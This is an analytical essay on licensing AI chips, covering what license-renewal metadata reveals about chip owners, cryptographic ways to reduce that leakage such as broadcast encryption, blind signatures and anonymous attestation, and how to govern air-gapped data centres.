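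Intel's discontinued licensing program measured use directly. Its meter certificate listed the processor's number with its power-on and feature counts, which the Linux kernel documentation calls utilization metrics. If the power-on count rose by 2,592,000 seconds in a 30-day month and a feature's count rose by 864,000, the processor was on all month and used the feature a third of the time. The customer's own operating system read the certificate, so the customer knew what it contained before sending it to anyone. An owner renewing Petrie's tokens might not realize that the dates reveal similar information.

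In Petrie's 2025 design, the meter counts operations instead of clock cycles. Idle time then uses none of the allowance, so the renewal dates track actual work more closely. They might also indicate the kind of work. Petrie suggests that some blocks could control addition and others the routing of data. If the issuer could tell the blocks apart, it might notice the routing blocks using up their allowances faster than usual, which could mean the company had started a job with heavy traffic between chips.

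### Restarts

Because a chip in the 2024 design loses the rest of its token when it powers off, an issuer can detect restarts. Even at top speed, an H100 PCIe card takes 6.6 days to use up a token, so if an owner orders replacements after three days, either the chips have restarted or the owner is building up a reserve. If 10,000 chips all need new tokens early on the same day, the data center has probably lost power or installed an update.

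An owner with saved tokens can restart a chip without contacting anyone, but the license time lost in restarts later increases the total number of tokens ordered. A chip running constantly at top speed uses about 55 tokens a year. If the owner orders 70 and saves none, the chip must have restarted at least 15 times.

Restarts also inflate the estimate of use. A chip that is busy half the time would normally need a token every 13.6 days. If it restarts after 6.8 days, the owner needs a new token then, and the chip looks constantly busy. An issuer could sometimes tell restarts from heavier use by looking at many chips together, since a power cut restarts a whole building's chips on one day, while heavier use shortens the intervals between renewals for weeks.

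The 2025 design gives the issuer a more exact time for each restart, since every start-up needs a new request.

### Batches and purchases

A list of device IDs shows how many chips a company wants to run. With the chipmaker's sales records, the issuer can also identify each chip's model and original buyer. If the list covers 10,000 H100s, the issuer can calculate that the company could do at most 8.6 × 10^23 operations a day.

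Changes to the list are informative too:

- A few thousand new IDs probably mean that the company has bought or rented more chips.
- An ID that disappears may belong to a chip that has broken, been sold or gone into storage.
- An ID that reappears in another company's request points to a resale, which may interest export officials.
- Chips that repeatedly restart together probably share a building, a power supply or a job.

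The same patterns might expose a smuggler. If a front company in Malaysia shipped 1,000 chips to Shenzhen, the chips would need no tokens on the way, so the company's requests might stop for two weeks and then resume for all 1,000 at once. But a company that knew this could keep requesting tokens every week and store them. Renewal patterns are therefore more reliable evidence about honest owners, who have no reason to disguise them, than about smugglers.

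### Tokens that run on calendar time

Petrie and Aarne note that a chip could measure a license's life with either a secure clock or a cycle counter. If the chip uses a clock and a token lasts 30 days, the owner renews every 30 days whether the chip is training a model, idling or unplugged. The formula for average use therefore no longer works, and the renewal dates don't reveal restarts, because a restart doesn't shorten the license.

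Calendar-based tokens still reveal which chips a company has and when it adds more. They also need a secure clock, which firmware can't add to a chip.

### A company prepares a large training run

Suppose an AI company has 8,000 H100s and renews their licenses about every 11 days, which suggests 60 percent use. In March, its request includes 12,000 IDs the issuer has never seen from it. For several weeks the new chips need tokens at irregular intervals, as if engineers were restarting them during testing. In May, all 20,000 chips restart on the same day. They then need a new token every 6.8 days until August, when the intervals lengthen again.

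The issuer could conclude that the company had more than doubled its computing power, finished testing in May and started something that kept every chip busy for 90 days. The chips did at most about 1.6 × 10^26 operations, more than 15 times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The issuer might also guess that a new model was on the way.

The issuer couldn't be sure, because the company might have trained several smaller models or started serving a finished model to many new customers. Training tends to keep chips steadily busy, while customer use often rises during the day and falls at night, but a token that lasts a week averages over the difference. Petrie's calculation in the 2025 paper assumes that each security block gets two licenses a day, which is often enough for an issuer to see whether use dropped overnight. Shorter tokens let an authority stop chips sooner, but they also give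 it a more detailed record of what the owner does.

An intruder who copied the issuer's database would see this history for every licensed company, along with the names of the employees who handle renewals. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a body with such information, or with control over other people's chips, would attract attackers even if it never misused its position. They also worry that a developer that learns of a rival's progress may speed up, and that even the fear of leaks could push companies to hurry at the expense of safety. Learning the start date and approximate size of a rival's training run could have this effect.

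Someone watching the network would learn less if the portal used encryption, but could usually still see the rough size of each message. If each device ID is 16 bytes, a list of 8,000 is 128 kilobytes and a list of 20,000 is 320 kilobytes. The observer could work out the format by licensing one chip of its own and watching the traffic, and would then see the company's growth in March without reading any of the requests. The 2025 design would be more conspicuous, because 20,000 chips with 1,000 blocks each would send about 320 megabytes of random numbers per round. Email, the simplest method Petrie suggests, is the least private, since the mail providers can usually read the list itself.

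### A military user

O'Gara and colleagues consider privacy especially important for government and military AI, because computing hardware is already a major target for espionage and reporting could create new ways for secrets to leak. License renewal could be one of them. Suppose a defense ministry with 2,000 chips gets its tokens from an issuer in an allied country, registers under a neutral name, and leaves the purpose field blank. The chipmaker's sales records may still connect the device IDs to the ministry. If commercial customers must declare a purpose and only a few users are exempt, the blank field itself marks the ministry as sensitive.

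The timing of renewals could matter more than the name. If the chips are normally in use 30 percent of the time, they need new tokens about every 23 days. If the interval suddenly falls to seven days, the ministry is probably using its chips much more heavily, perhaps to analyze images before an operation. An enemy that had broken into the issuer's database would see the change and have a warning.

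Restarts could reveal just as much in a war. After a strike on a power station, the enemy would learn from a wave of requests that the data center had lost power and come back. If the requests didn't resume, the site might still be down. The ministry could use saved tokens to delay the requests, but with the 2025 design it would have to contact the issuer before the chips could do anything.

Joint licensing would make this worse. If the United States and China agreed that both must sign every token, to assure each other that neither could cheat, an American military cluster would have to disclose its device IDs to China, and a Chinese cluster would have to disclose its IDs to the United States. Each side would get a partial inventory of the other's chips and a record of when those chips needed more tokens.

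Companies and ministries would have to trust every organization that handled their requests to protect the records. A commercial company may accept this, especially if it already sends Nvidia far more detailed telemetry. A military probably wouldn't trust a foreign issuer with the records, and might not want a civilian agency at home to hold them either.

### What happened with certificate checks on the web

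Web security has a documented case of a routine check that revealed information about people through metadata. Browsers confirm that they have reached the real website by using certificates signed by organizations called certificate authorities. An authority sometimes has to revoke a certificate, for instance because someone has stolen the website's private key. The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) let a browser ask the authority whether a particular certificate was still good.

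The security blogger Helme, in *Let's Encrypt to end OCSP support in 2025*, gives the example of someone visiting an adult website. The browser asks the authority whether the site's certificate has been revoked. The certificate identifies the site and the internet address helps to identify the visitor, so the authority can track the person's browsing in real time.

Let's Encrypt, a certificate authority, shut down its OCSP service on August 6, 2025, mainly for this reason. Aas (2025) explained in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* that Let's Encrypt didn't keep the information, but that an authority could keep it by accident or be legally forced by a government to collect it. At its peak the service handled about 340 billion requests a month. Akamai, a company that runs servers for other organizations, answered most of them, so a contractor could see more of the queries than Let's Encrypt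 could.

Let's Encrypt now publishes lists of revoked certificates instead of supporting OCSP. Its *Ending OCSP Support in 2025* describes both as ways to communicate the same information. Software with a copy of the lists can check a certificate without telling the authority which website the user is visiting.

A license issuer would be in a similar position to an OCSP operator. It could learn a lot from very short requests, and its promise to delete the records would not bind a court or a later government. A chipmaker that distributed the tokens would have a view much like Akamai's.

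But licensing is harder to fix. Certificates work unless an authority revokes them, so a published list needs to include only the revoked ones. A published file of licenses would need a token for every chip that should keep running, because chips stop without one. Let's Encrypt could also give up information about who was visiting a website because it didn't need it. A license issuer may want to know who is running a chip, because otherwise it can't decide whom to refuse.

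Most web users didn't know that their browsers were contacting certificate authorities, whereas a chip owner knows that it is applying for a license. But a web user's request was one of billions, while a license issuer might have only a few hundred large customers. A company with 20,000 chips would be easy to pick out even if its name were missing from the form.

Petrie and Aarne describe a choice within a computing cluster that resembles the one between OCSP and published lists. In their flexHEG design, the secure processor beside each AI chip needs the public keys of the chips it will exchange data with. It can either request the keys and permission to connect from an outside governance system, or look up the keys in a table stored on site. The requests would show the authority which chips were about to work together, which it could at best guess from renewal dates, while the on-site table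 would reveal nothing to it. Petrie and Aarne think the requests could provide useful transparency for international agreements, although every cluster would have to contact the authority before starting work.

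## How can renewal be made to reveal less, and what does that cost?

An owner can hide how it uses its chips by making its renewal requests look the same whatever the chips are doing. The simplest measures need only a change of routine, while stronger ones need cryptography developed for digital cash, pay television and video discs. The main licensing proposals for AI chips don't include this cryptography.

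### Ordering on a fixed schedule

A company can order one 30-day token for each of its chips on the first of every month, including chips that have been idle. Neither the issuer nor someone watching the network can then tell from the orders how busy the chips were or when they restarted, though the issuer still sees which chips the company has. Petrie's 2024 design already allows this, and the company can do it on its own.

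The issuer loses some control. A chip that runs 60 percent of the time needs about seven of those tokens a year, so its owner ends the year with five left over, enough to run the chip for five months after the issuer cuts it off. Petrie's remedy for stockpiling, a signed statement of which tokens the chip has used, would reveal the usage that the schedule hid, since seven tokens out of twelve means roughly 60 percent use. The chip could instead sign a yes-or-no answer to a question such as whether it has used every token up to number 58. That reveals less, but the answer would also be no for a chip that had merely been idle for months, and its owner would have to explain why.

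Expiry dates avoid the problem on chips that have a secure clock. If a token has both a budget and a time window, as in *Resourced Authority*, any unused budget expires when the window ends. The issuer could then include spare tokens to cover restarts at almost no risk, because a chip can't run for more than 30 days in a 30-day window, however many tokens it holds.

### Asking less often

The issuer could also send a whole year's tokens in January. It would learn nothing more until the next January, but it couldn't stop the chips before then either. If the issuer sends tokens *c* times a year, each batch expires when the next one is due, and violations are discovered on random days, the average revocation delay is 365/(2*c*) days.

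| Batches a year | Average delay | Longest delay | Computing by 1,000 H100s during the average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 3.5 days | 7 days | 3 × 10^23 operations |
| 12 | 15 days | 1 month | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 4 | 46 days | 3 months | 3.9 × 10^24 |
| 1 | 183 days | 1 year | 1.6 × 10^25 |

When the issuer halves the number of contacts, it doubles the delay before a refusal to renew takes effect. Quarterly batches of licenses might suit a cloud company with a good record, but they would be too slow for a government that wanted to be able to pause AI development within weeks.

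Licenses can't be issued in advance in Petrie's 2025 off-switch design, because each security block needs a signature on a random number it has just generated. The owner could still disguise its activity by sending the same quantity of random numbers every day, inventing some when its chips generate too few. A signature on an invented 128-bit number is useless, since no block will ever generate that number. But the issuer can't tell an invented number from one generated by a smuggled chip, so a front company could use the same method to hide license requests for smuggled chips.

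### Sending requests through someone else

Petrie's 2024 plan to have chipmakers deliver license tokens would save the regulator work, but it would do little for privacy if owners still apply to the regulator directly.

Renewal would reveal even less if the chipmaker also collected the applications. Once a week, it could merge the lists from all its customers, sort the device IDs and send them to the regulator as one file. The regulator would no longer see network addresses, employee names or the hour at which a particular company applied. It could still refuse any ID, but it could no longer question applicants or easily tell when an ID had moved from one company's request to another's, which is one of the few signs of resale that renewal offers.

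The chipmaker would see everything the regulator no longer saw. It would learn little new about a company that already streams telemetry to Nvidia, but it might learn a lot about a defense ministry. A relay is better for the ministry, because the owner encrypts its request so that only the issuer can read it, and an independent relay forwards it without the sender's address. The relay then knows who sent the request, and the issuer knows which chips it covers. This protection fails if the two share records, whether by choice or under a court order. Even if they don't, the device IDs can still be traced to the original buyer through the chipmaker's sales records.

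### Publishing every token

The owner doesn't need to request tokens if the issuer publishes all of them. At about 100 bytes per token, a file covering 4.2 million chips would be about 420 megabytes per licensing period, or 22 gigabytes a year if licenses are renewed weekly. An ordinary office connection could download that.

The owner has to get the whole file. A company with 20,000 chips needs only two megabytes of it, but requesting just that part would show the server's operator which chips the company runs. Owners could download the file from a mirror site or get it from each other, because the signatures protect the tokens no matter who copies the file.

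The request then reveals nothing, but the file shows which device IDs hold licenses. A competitor who knew which IDs a company had bought could check how many were still listed. New IDs would show roughly how fast the chipmaker was selling, and a missing ID would suggest a theft, a breakdown or a refused license. How much this matters depends on who can match IDs to owners. Ansari mentions a proposal to record chips on a blockchain as part of a global registry. If outsiders could read that registry, they could match each ID in the token file to a company.

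The issuer can still stop any chip by leaving it out of the next published file, which is its main power. But it gives up the regular applications that would force a front company to stay in business. With a published file, the company needs to register only once, and can then close its office and download tokens from anywhere. The issuer also can't ask for proof that a chip has used its earlier tokens, so published tokens need expiry dates even more than private ones do.

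### Publishing a list of refusals instead

Most chips will be in good standing most of the time, so a file that names every licensed chip is wasteful. Broadcast encryption lets the issuer publish a file whose size depends instead on how many chips it refuses. Every chip receives the same encrypted message, but the chips the issuer has refused can't decrypt it.

The best-known method is the subset-difference scheme, which Naor, Naor and Lotspiech designed in 2001 for devices that are often offline and can't keep track of earlier messages (*Revocation and Tracing Schemes for Stateless Receivers*). In *An Analysis of the Naor-Naor-Lotspiech Subset Difference Algorithm*, Bhattacherjee and Sarkar call it the most popular scheme of its kind because video disc copy protection uses it.

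To license AI chips this way, the issuer would place them at the ends of the branches of a binary tree. With 4.2 million chips (2^22), the tree splits 22 times. Each period the issuer picks a fresh random key, which I will call the period key, and a chip runs only if it can recover that key. The issuer divides the permitted chips into groups of the form "everyone under this branch except everyone under that smaller branch," and encrypts the period key once for each group. Eight chips are enough to show how this works:

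| Chips refused | Groups that cover the rest | Encrypted copies |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1–8 except 3 | 1 |
| 5 and 6 | 1–8 except 5–6 | 1 |
| 3 and 6 | 1–4 except 3; 5–8 except 6 | 2 |
| 1 and 3 | 1–8 except 1–4; 1–2 except 1; 3–4 except 3 | 3 |

The last row gives the worst case. If the issuer refuses *r* chips, it needs at most 2*r* − 1 encrypted copies, and in simulations with the refused chips chosen at random it needed about 1.25*r*.

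Each chip must be able to compute the key of every group it belongs to and of no other group. Storing all those keys would take up millions of entries on each chip, so the scheme derives them from a few hundred secret labels. A one-way function turns the label of any branch into three outputs: a label for the left half, a label for the right half, and the key for the group that excludes that branch. A chip holds the labels of the branches that split off from its own path through the tree, so it can compute the key for excluding any branch except the ones it sits on. It belongs to 22 subtrees, with heights from 1 to 22, and needs one label per level of each subtree's height, or 253 labels in total. It also stores one key for periods when the issuer refuses no chips. At 16 bytes each, these 254 items take up about four kilobytes.

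#### How small is the message?

If the issuer refuses 10,000 of the 4.2 million chips, the encrypted copies take up at most 320 kilobytes. Each chip also has to find the copy meant for it. AACS LA's *Advanced Access Content System* (2019), the specification for Blu-ray and HD DVD discs, adds a five-byte label to each 16-byte copy. With these labels, the copies would take up at most 420 kilobytes, a thousandth of the size of the published token file, and about 270 kilobytes on average.

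The file shrinks much further if the issuer gives each buyer neighboring places in the tree. Suppose the 10,000 chips belong to ten front companies with 1,000 each, and each company has its own branch of 1,024 places. The issuer then refuses ten branches, which takes at most 19 encrypted copies, or 399 bytes. Naor and colleagues also point out that the issuer can treat all unassigned places as refused, which adds at most one refusal per level of the tree, or 22 here. Doing so would keep chips stolen before sale from ever starting.

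Disc makers have tested the principle at scale. Each disc carries a block of encrypted keys that is the same for every player. If a player belongs to none of the groups in the block, the licensing body has revoked it. Naor and colleagues compared their scheme with an earlier method for DVD Audio, which reserved three megabytes for the block. In that space, the earlier method could revoke about 10,000 devices and theirs could revoke about 250,000.

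#### What broadcast encryption costs

The issuer would learn nothing from a chip's owner after the sale, just as with published tokens, and outsiders would see only which places in the tree it had refused. The issuer could still refuse any single chip, or pause all of them by publishing no new message. It could not give buyers different allowances without running a separate tree for each, because every chip that recovers the period key gets the same running time. Chips would also have to accept each numbered message only once, as they do with Petrie's license IDs. Otherwise an owner could reload an old message indefinitely.

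A bigger drawback is that every chip would have to hold secrets, which Petrie's chips don't need. The 254 labels come to about 32,500 bits, far too many for the spare fuses he expects on existing chips. A chip with a device key could keep the labels encrypted in ordinary memory, and because the labels never change, an owner would gain nothing by restoring an old copy. But an attacker who extracted the labels from one permitted chip and found a way to load them into refused chips could make all of those chips work again.

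Naor and colleagues answer this with tracing. Someone who obtains a pirate device sends it altered messages that leave out one group of receivers after another, finds the group whose omission affects the device, and keeps splitting that group in half until they identify whose keys the device contains. The center then revokes those keys. A customs service that seized a few smuggled chips could in principle do the same, although smuggled AI chips in a Chinese data center are much harder to get than pirate disc players.

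The scheme also works poorly with the 2025 off-switch, which has many separate security blocks. The chip would need 32.5 million secret bits if each of 1,000 blocks stored its own 254 labels, but if the blocks shared one set, an attacker could concentrate on attacking that set.

### Signing a request without seeing it

Published files work only if a chip can use a token that the issuer made without receiving anything from that chip. Where chips must send a fresh random number, the owner can hide that number with a blind signature, which lets the issuer sign a message without seeing it. David Chaum invented the technique to make digital payments untraceable. *RSA Blind Signatures* (Denis, Jacobs and Wood, 2023) describes a modern version.

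The issuer has a public key consisting of two numbers, *n* and *e*, and a private number *d*. The numbers are related so that raising anything to the power *e* and then to the power *d*, and keeping only the remainder after division by *n*, gives back the original. Renewal would go like this:

1. The chip generates a random number. The owner's computer encodes it as *m*.
2. The owner's computer picks another random number, *r*, and sends the issuer z = m · r^e mod n.
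3. The issuer signs what it received and returns t = z^d mod n, which equals m^d · r mod n.
4. The owner's computer divides out *r* to get s = t · r^(−1) mod n, which equals m^d mod n.
5. The chip checks that s^e mod n equals *m*, and adds one allowance to its meter.

A small example shows why the issuer learns nothing. Take n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, and suppose the chip's number is 5 and the owner picks r = 2. The owner sends 5 × 2^3 = 40, which is 7 mod 33. The issuer returns 7^7, which is 28 mod 33. Dividing by 2 gives 14, and 14^3 mod 33 is 5, so the chip accepts. The issuer saw only 7 and 28, and would have seen the same values if the chip's number had been 2 and the owner had picked r = 26. Every other valid number also has an r that produces these values.

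Blinding would also stop a dishonest chipmaker from using the random numbers in Petrie's 2025 design to leak stolen data. If the owner's own computer multiplies each number by a random factor *r* before sending it, the issuer can't read anything the chip hid in it. But the owner has to choose *r* with software it trusts. Denis and colleagues warn that someone who controls the random values in the protocol could encode information in them, such as the computer's network address.

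#### How the issuer limits what it can't read

An issuer that can't see the message it signs can't write an allowance or a date into it. Instead, it can use a separate signing key for each kind of token, so that all tokens signed with the same key have the same allowance and dates. One key might mean "10^15 clock cycles, valid in March," and chips would reject its signatures after March.

The issuer can still limit how many licenses a company gets by counting the requests it signs. If a company has permission to run 10,000 chips, the issuer signs 10,000 requests per period for that company's account and then stops. Denis and colleagues cite a proof that someone who has obtained *n* signatures can't produce *n* + 1 valid tokens. The proof rests on an assumption about how hard RSA is to break.

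But the issuer no longer knows which 10,000 chips it is licensing. If an inspector finds 50 of them missing, the issuer can cut the company's quota by 50, but the company can let 50 of its remaining chips go idle and send their tokens to the missing ones in Shenzhen. An approved company could also sell spare signatures to a buyer the issuer had turned down. The issuer can be sure of preventing this only by refusing the company's whole account.

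Blinding has fewer drawbacks than this suggests in the 2025 design, because the random numbers there don't identify the chip anyway. The drawbacks are mainly practical. An RSA signature with a 2,048-bit key takes 256 bytes, so 20,000 chips with 1,000 blocks each would send about five gigabytes per round, compared with 320 megabytes of plain random numbers. Petrie's design also wires the public key permanently into each block, so changing the key every month would require an extra certificate that the blocks could check.

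His suggestion of using different keys for different batches of chips would limit the damage if someone stole one key, but it would reduce privacy because the key used for each request would reveal which batch the chip came from. If one company had bought a whole batch, the key would identify that company.

#### Hiding when tokens are spent

The company still logs in for each token, so the issuer sees when each company asks. Blind signatures can hide this too. In January the issuer blindly signs a year's supply of coupons for each approved company. Whenever a chip needs a token, the company sends a coupon and the chip's random number through a relay that hides the company's address. The issuer checks that the coupon hasn't been used and signs the number. It knows how many coupons each company received and how many have been used in total, but not which company used each one.

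A company caught smuggling in February would then hold coupons that the issuer couldn't tell from anyone else's. The issuer could cancel them only by retiring the signing key, which would also cancel every honest company's coupons. It would then have to issue new ones to everyone except the smuggler. Shorter-lived coupons would reduce the damage but require regular contact again.

### Proving membership without a name

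A chip can also request its own token anonymously, using a group signature to prove that it is one of the registered chips without revealing which. Any member of a group can sign for the group, and outsiders can check the signature against a single public key. *Short Group Signatures* (Boneh, Boyen and Shacham, 2004) describes signatures about as long as an ordinary RSA signature, so size isn't an obstacle.

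Computer makers met the same problem with the Trusted Platform Module, a security chip in personal computers that can provide evidence of what software the machine is running. An early plan relied on an intermediary that knew each module's identity and issued it temporary credentials, but anyone who obtained the intermediary's records could undo the anonymity. The industry group behind the module then adopted direct anonymous attestation, which is like a group signature that nobody can trace to the signer. Intel developed a variant called Enhanced Privacy ID and later used it for SGX, the protected area in its processors. *Enhanced Privacy ID* (Brickell and Li, 2009) gives a graphics chip as an example of a device that might need to prove it is genuine.

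An issuer can limit each chip to one license per period without learning which chip is asking. The chip holds a secret number *f*. For each licensing period, everyone computes the same public number *B* from the period's name, say "week 14." The chip's request includes *N* = *B*^*f* modulo a large number, with a proof that it used the *f* in its credential. If the same chip asks again in week 14, *N* is the same and the issuer refuses. In week 15, *B* is different, and the issuer can't tell that the two values of *N* came from the same chip. If an attacker copies one chip's secret into 1,000 others, their requests in any given week will all have the same *N*, and the issuer will grant only one.

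Shorter periods give more privacy. If *B* changes every week, the issuer can't follow a chip from one week to the next. If *B* never changed, *N* would be a permanent pseudonym. The issuer could then build a history for each chip and would need only one clue to attach a name to it.

#### Ways to refuse an anonymous chip

Suppose the inspector in Malaysia reports that device 4711 is missing. Because the requests are anonymous, the issuer cannot tell which ones came from that device. There are three partial remedies.

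If someone extracts a chip's secret *f* and publishes it, the issuer can compute B^f and reject any request that matches. This stops copied keys but not a smuggled chip that is still intact, because nobody knows that chip's secret.

**List an old signature.** Intel's variant lets the issuer refuse whichever device made a particular earlier signature. A device that asks for a token must prove, for each signature on a list, that it didn't make it. For licensing, each chip could sign one statement at registration. The issuer would file the signature under the chip's device ID and add it to the list if the chip went missing. This is the most promising of the three options, but the issuer's work grows with the list. With 10,000 signatures listed and 4.2 million chips renewing weekly, the issuer would have to check about 70,000 proofs every second. It could also abuse the list to find out whether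 a suspected company was using a particular honest chip, by listing that chip's signature for a week and watching whether the company's service faltered.

**A third party could open the signatures.** In an ordinary group signature scheme, a manager holds an opening key that reveals the signer. The issuer could run the licensing while a court, or several governments acting together, held that key. Owners would have to trust the keyholder, and an investigator would need the keyholder's help to search a week's requests for one chip.

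### Can an issuer refuse a chip it doesn't recognize?

The issuer can refuse a particular chip only if it can identify that chip in a request, a file of licensed chips, or a file of refused chips.

| Measure | What the issuer still learns | Can it refuse one chip? | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly orders of fixed size | Which chips each owner has | Yes, once saved tokens run out | Possible with Petrie's 2024 tokens |
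| A year's tokens at once | The same, once a year | Yes, up to a year late | Possible with Petrie's 2024 tokens |
| Delivery by the chipmaker | Device IDs | Yes | Proposed by Petrie for AI chips, to save work |
| Published tokens | Nothing after registration | Yes | Similar to revocation lists on the web |
| Broadcast encryption | Nothing after registration | Yes | Video discs and pay television |
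| Blind signatures | How many tokens each account gets | No | Digital cash |
| Anonymous attestation | How many chips are asking | Only with extra machinery | Personal computers |

O'Gara and colleagues do not specify how an issuer should hand out licenses. The privacy safeguards they list are mostly other measures, such as limiting who may see the data, requiring the owner's consent to each disclosure, and publishing designs so that developers can inspect them.

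With published tokens or broadcast encryption, the issuer keeps a complete list of chips and learns nothing about their use, but it still needs to know whom to refuse. Since it hears nothing from owners, it has to get that information from inspectors, location checks or the police, so each of these measures makes the licensing scheme more dependent on monitoring by others. Losing the renewal requests probably matters little for catching smugglers, who can disguise them.

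Cryptography can hide which owner is renewing a license, but this protects less when there are few owners to hide among. Petrie notes that large companies own most AI chips, and O'Gara and colleagues count only a handful of developers at the frontier, who may use more than 100,000 chips each. Suppose 4.2 million chips renew anonymously every week and one week the total jumps by 100,000. Very few companies could have caused that, and a news report about a new data center may reveal which one did. A burst of 100,000 requests within an hour of a power cut in Virginia could identify an owner in the same way.

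A small owner is much better hidden than a large one. A defense ministry with 2,000 chips accounts for about one request in 2,000, and if it renews on the same schedule as everyone else, its requests don't stand out. Unfortunately, a front company with 1,000 chips would be hidden in the same way.

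## How can air-gapped facilities be governed?

Even when cryptography hides a license renewal, the owner has to exchange messages with the issuer or at least download a file. At an air-gapped facility, a person has to carry in whatever the chips need and carry out whatever the authority wants to know.

### Who keeps AI chips off the network?

Governments use air-gapped AI systems for classified work. In 2024 Microsoft set up a GPT-4 service for US intelligence agencies on a cloud with no internet connection, and Google sells a version of its cloud that customers can run in isolation.

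AI companies might air-gap their facilities to protect model weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it. At one byte per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up a terabyte. A thief could send that over a one-gigabit connection in a little over two hours, but with an air gap would have to carry a disk past the guards. Chips that serve the public need a connection, so a company could isolate only the chips it uses for research and training.

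The number of air-gapped facilities is unclear. Trade associations have argued that the Chip Security Act is unworkable because many data centers are air-gapped, but they gave no figure. CAIS Action Fund replies in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill accepts audits and certifications, which don't need a network.

### Why a courier can't carry a ping

Someone could carry telemetry out of an air-gapped facility, because Nvidia's monitoring software can write its output to a local file. But few security officers would release a detailed record of how busy a classified site is.

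A timed challenge cannot locate a chip in an air-gapped facility. If a courier takes an hour to bring in the nonce and return with the signature, the reply proves only that the chip is within 540 million kilometers of the landmark server, so it could be anywhere on Earth. The signature still proves that somebody recently had access to the chip's device key, but it does not show where the key was used.

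O'Gara and colleagues list compatibility with air gaps among the open questions for location verification. They suggest satellites as an alternative to the internet, but an antenna that sends replies is itself an outside connection. A receiver is easier to accept because no data would leave the site. A chip could work out its position from digitally signed satellite signals, such as Galileo's, and refuse to run in a forbidden country. The owner might replay signals recorded elsewhere, so O'Gara and colleagues think such a system may need a secure clock near the chip.

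### Carrying tokens in by hand

Petrie suggests that owners of air-gapped chips collect the device IDs and send them to the regulator. For a site with 20,000 chips, the first delivery might go like this:

1. A technician inside reads the device IDs into a file of about 320 kilobytes.
2. A security officer compares the file with the site's inventory, and a courier carries it out.
3. A colleague with an internet connection sends it to the issuer by email or through a web portal.
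4. The issuer signs one token per chip and returns a file of about two megabytes.
5. The colleague copies the file to a new disc, and the courier carries it in.
6. The technician loads each token onto its chip.

Later deliveries need only steps 4 to 6, because the issuer already has the list. The site sends a new list only when its chips change.

With Petrie's 2025 off-switch, a courier would have to carry 320 megabytes of random numbers out of the facility twice a day, and the security officer couldn't check them for hidden data. An air-gapped site could realistically use that design only with a license issuer inside the perimeter.

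### A sealed issuer inside the perimeter

The regulator could install a tamper-resistant box at the site that signs licenses with its own key. The regulator would also give the box a signed certificate that lists the site's device IDs and sets a quota, say 600,000 chip-days, enough to run 20,000 chips for 30 days. Each chip would check the certificate against the regulator's public key before accepting licenses from the box.

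An air-gapped site can license its chips without sending anything out. When a chip starts up, it sends a random number to an on-site box and gets back a signed one-day license. The box subtracts a chip-day from its quota, and when the quota runs out it signs no more licenses until a courier brings a new one.

This arrangement fixes several weaknesses of hand-carried tokens. A restart wastes at most a day of license time, the chips don't burn fuses to record used tokens, and a broken chip doesn't leave behind tokens that no other chip can use.

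However, it leaves a valuable key in the owner's hands for years. An owner who extracted the key could license all 20,000 chips indefinitely, whereas an owner who attacked the chips themselves would have to succeed on each one. The certificate keeps a stolen key from working on anyone else's chips. Inspectors would need to check the box's seals, and the owner would want to confirm that the box contained no hidden transmitter.

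### A link that only lets data in

A site can also receive tokens through a data diode, a connection that can physically carry data in only one direction. A common kind is an optical fiber with a light source at the outer end and only a detector at the inner end.

The issuer could send new tokens to an air-gapped site every week through a one-way link. The site couldn't report a damaged file, so the issuer would have to send each file several times. A receive-only satellite antenna would also work for tokens that the issuer publishes to everyone.

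The authority learns nothing from the link but can stop the chips much faster, because the site no longer needs a large reserve of tokens. However, weekly tokens could use up an existing chip's spare fuses, and a site with idle chips could still stockpile tokens that don't expire.

### A landmark server next door

If signals can't reach a distant landmark server, the authority can put a sealed one in the building. It would challenge each chip over the site's internal network. If signing and sending the reply took one millisecond, the chip would have to be within 150 kilometers of the server.

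Checking chips against a local server shows that they are near the server, but not where the server is. An owner could ship both to Shenzhen and still get perfect results. The authority would have to fix the server in place, seal it, and inspect it from time to time.

The server could keep its records until an inspector came to read them, or the site could release a one-line monthly report, such as "19,996 of 20,000 chips answered." *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes this kind of limit for monitoring devices in AI data centers. The owner would physically restrict the devices to agreed amounts and kinds of data, often by keeping them off the internet, and trusted chips on site could analyze what they collected. Someone might bribe staff to bypass the limits, but the owner already accepts that risk for everything else it stores there.

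One box could time each chip's replies and issue a daily license only to chips that had just answered quickly. If the owner moved 50 chips to Shenzhen, they would stop working within a day, even if a hidden cable connected them to the box, because their replies would arrive too late. This would work without the authority receiving any reports.

### Inspectors and sworn statements

Feldgoise discussed with Tavenner the two methods that passed CSET's test. A site that can't answer pings can use only physical inspections, the less cost-effective of the two.

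As at the front company's site in Malaysia, the inspector would test randomly chosen chips. If 200 of the 20,000 chips were missing, testing about 300 would give a 95 percent chance of picking at least one of them. If only 50 were missing, the inspector would have to test more than 1,100 for the same chance.

The timing of the visit matters as much as the sample. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the bill's "periodic" audits don't have to be random or at short notice, so an owner could rearrange a site before the auditors arrived. That objection is sound, but a secure facility can't admit strangers at an hour's notice, so the authority could keep a small group of inspectors who already have clearance.

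Video is a poor substitute for on-site inspection. Avellar and Grunewald describe walkthroughs in which a remote auditor tells staff where to point the camera, but warn that owners could stage the scene or generate it with AI. A classified site would also be reluctant to allow a live camera. Avellar and Grunewald suggest accrediting private auditors to supplement the Bureau of Industry and Security's small staff, and some of those auditors could hold security clearances.

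The site's operator could instead submit a sworn statement. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), a version of the Chip Security Act offered for the annual defense bill, would let a company with US headquarters periodically attest that all its chips are accounted for. The company would have to certify that it continuously controls the chips' operation, repair and disposal. An American cloud company running a data center for an allied ministry could probably meet that condition.

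The condition covers repair and disposal because an owner can hide a diversion by reporting working chips as broken. At the failure rate Avellar and Grunewald cite, 20,000 chips would produce about 90 replacements a year, so a site that reported 400 should expect questions.

Apart from what such comparisons reveal, the authority learns only what the operator chooses to swear to, so it should accept sworn statements only from established operators with a business to lose.

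### Leaving the site alone

An authority can also exempt air-gapped sites. Huizenga's text would impose no requirements on chips in the United States, so an American weapons laboratory would not have to prove anything about its chips there.

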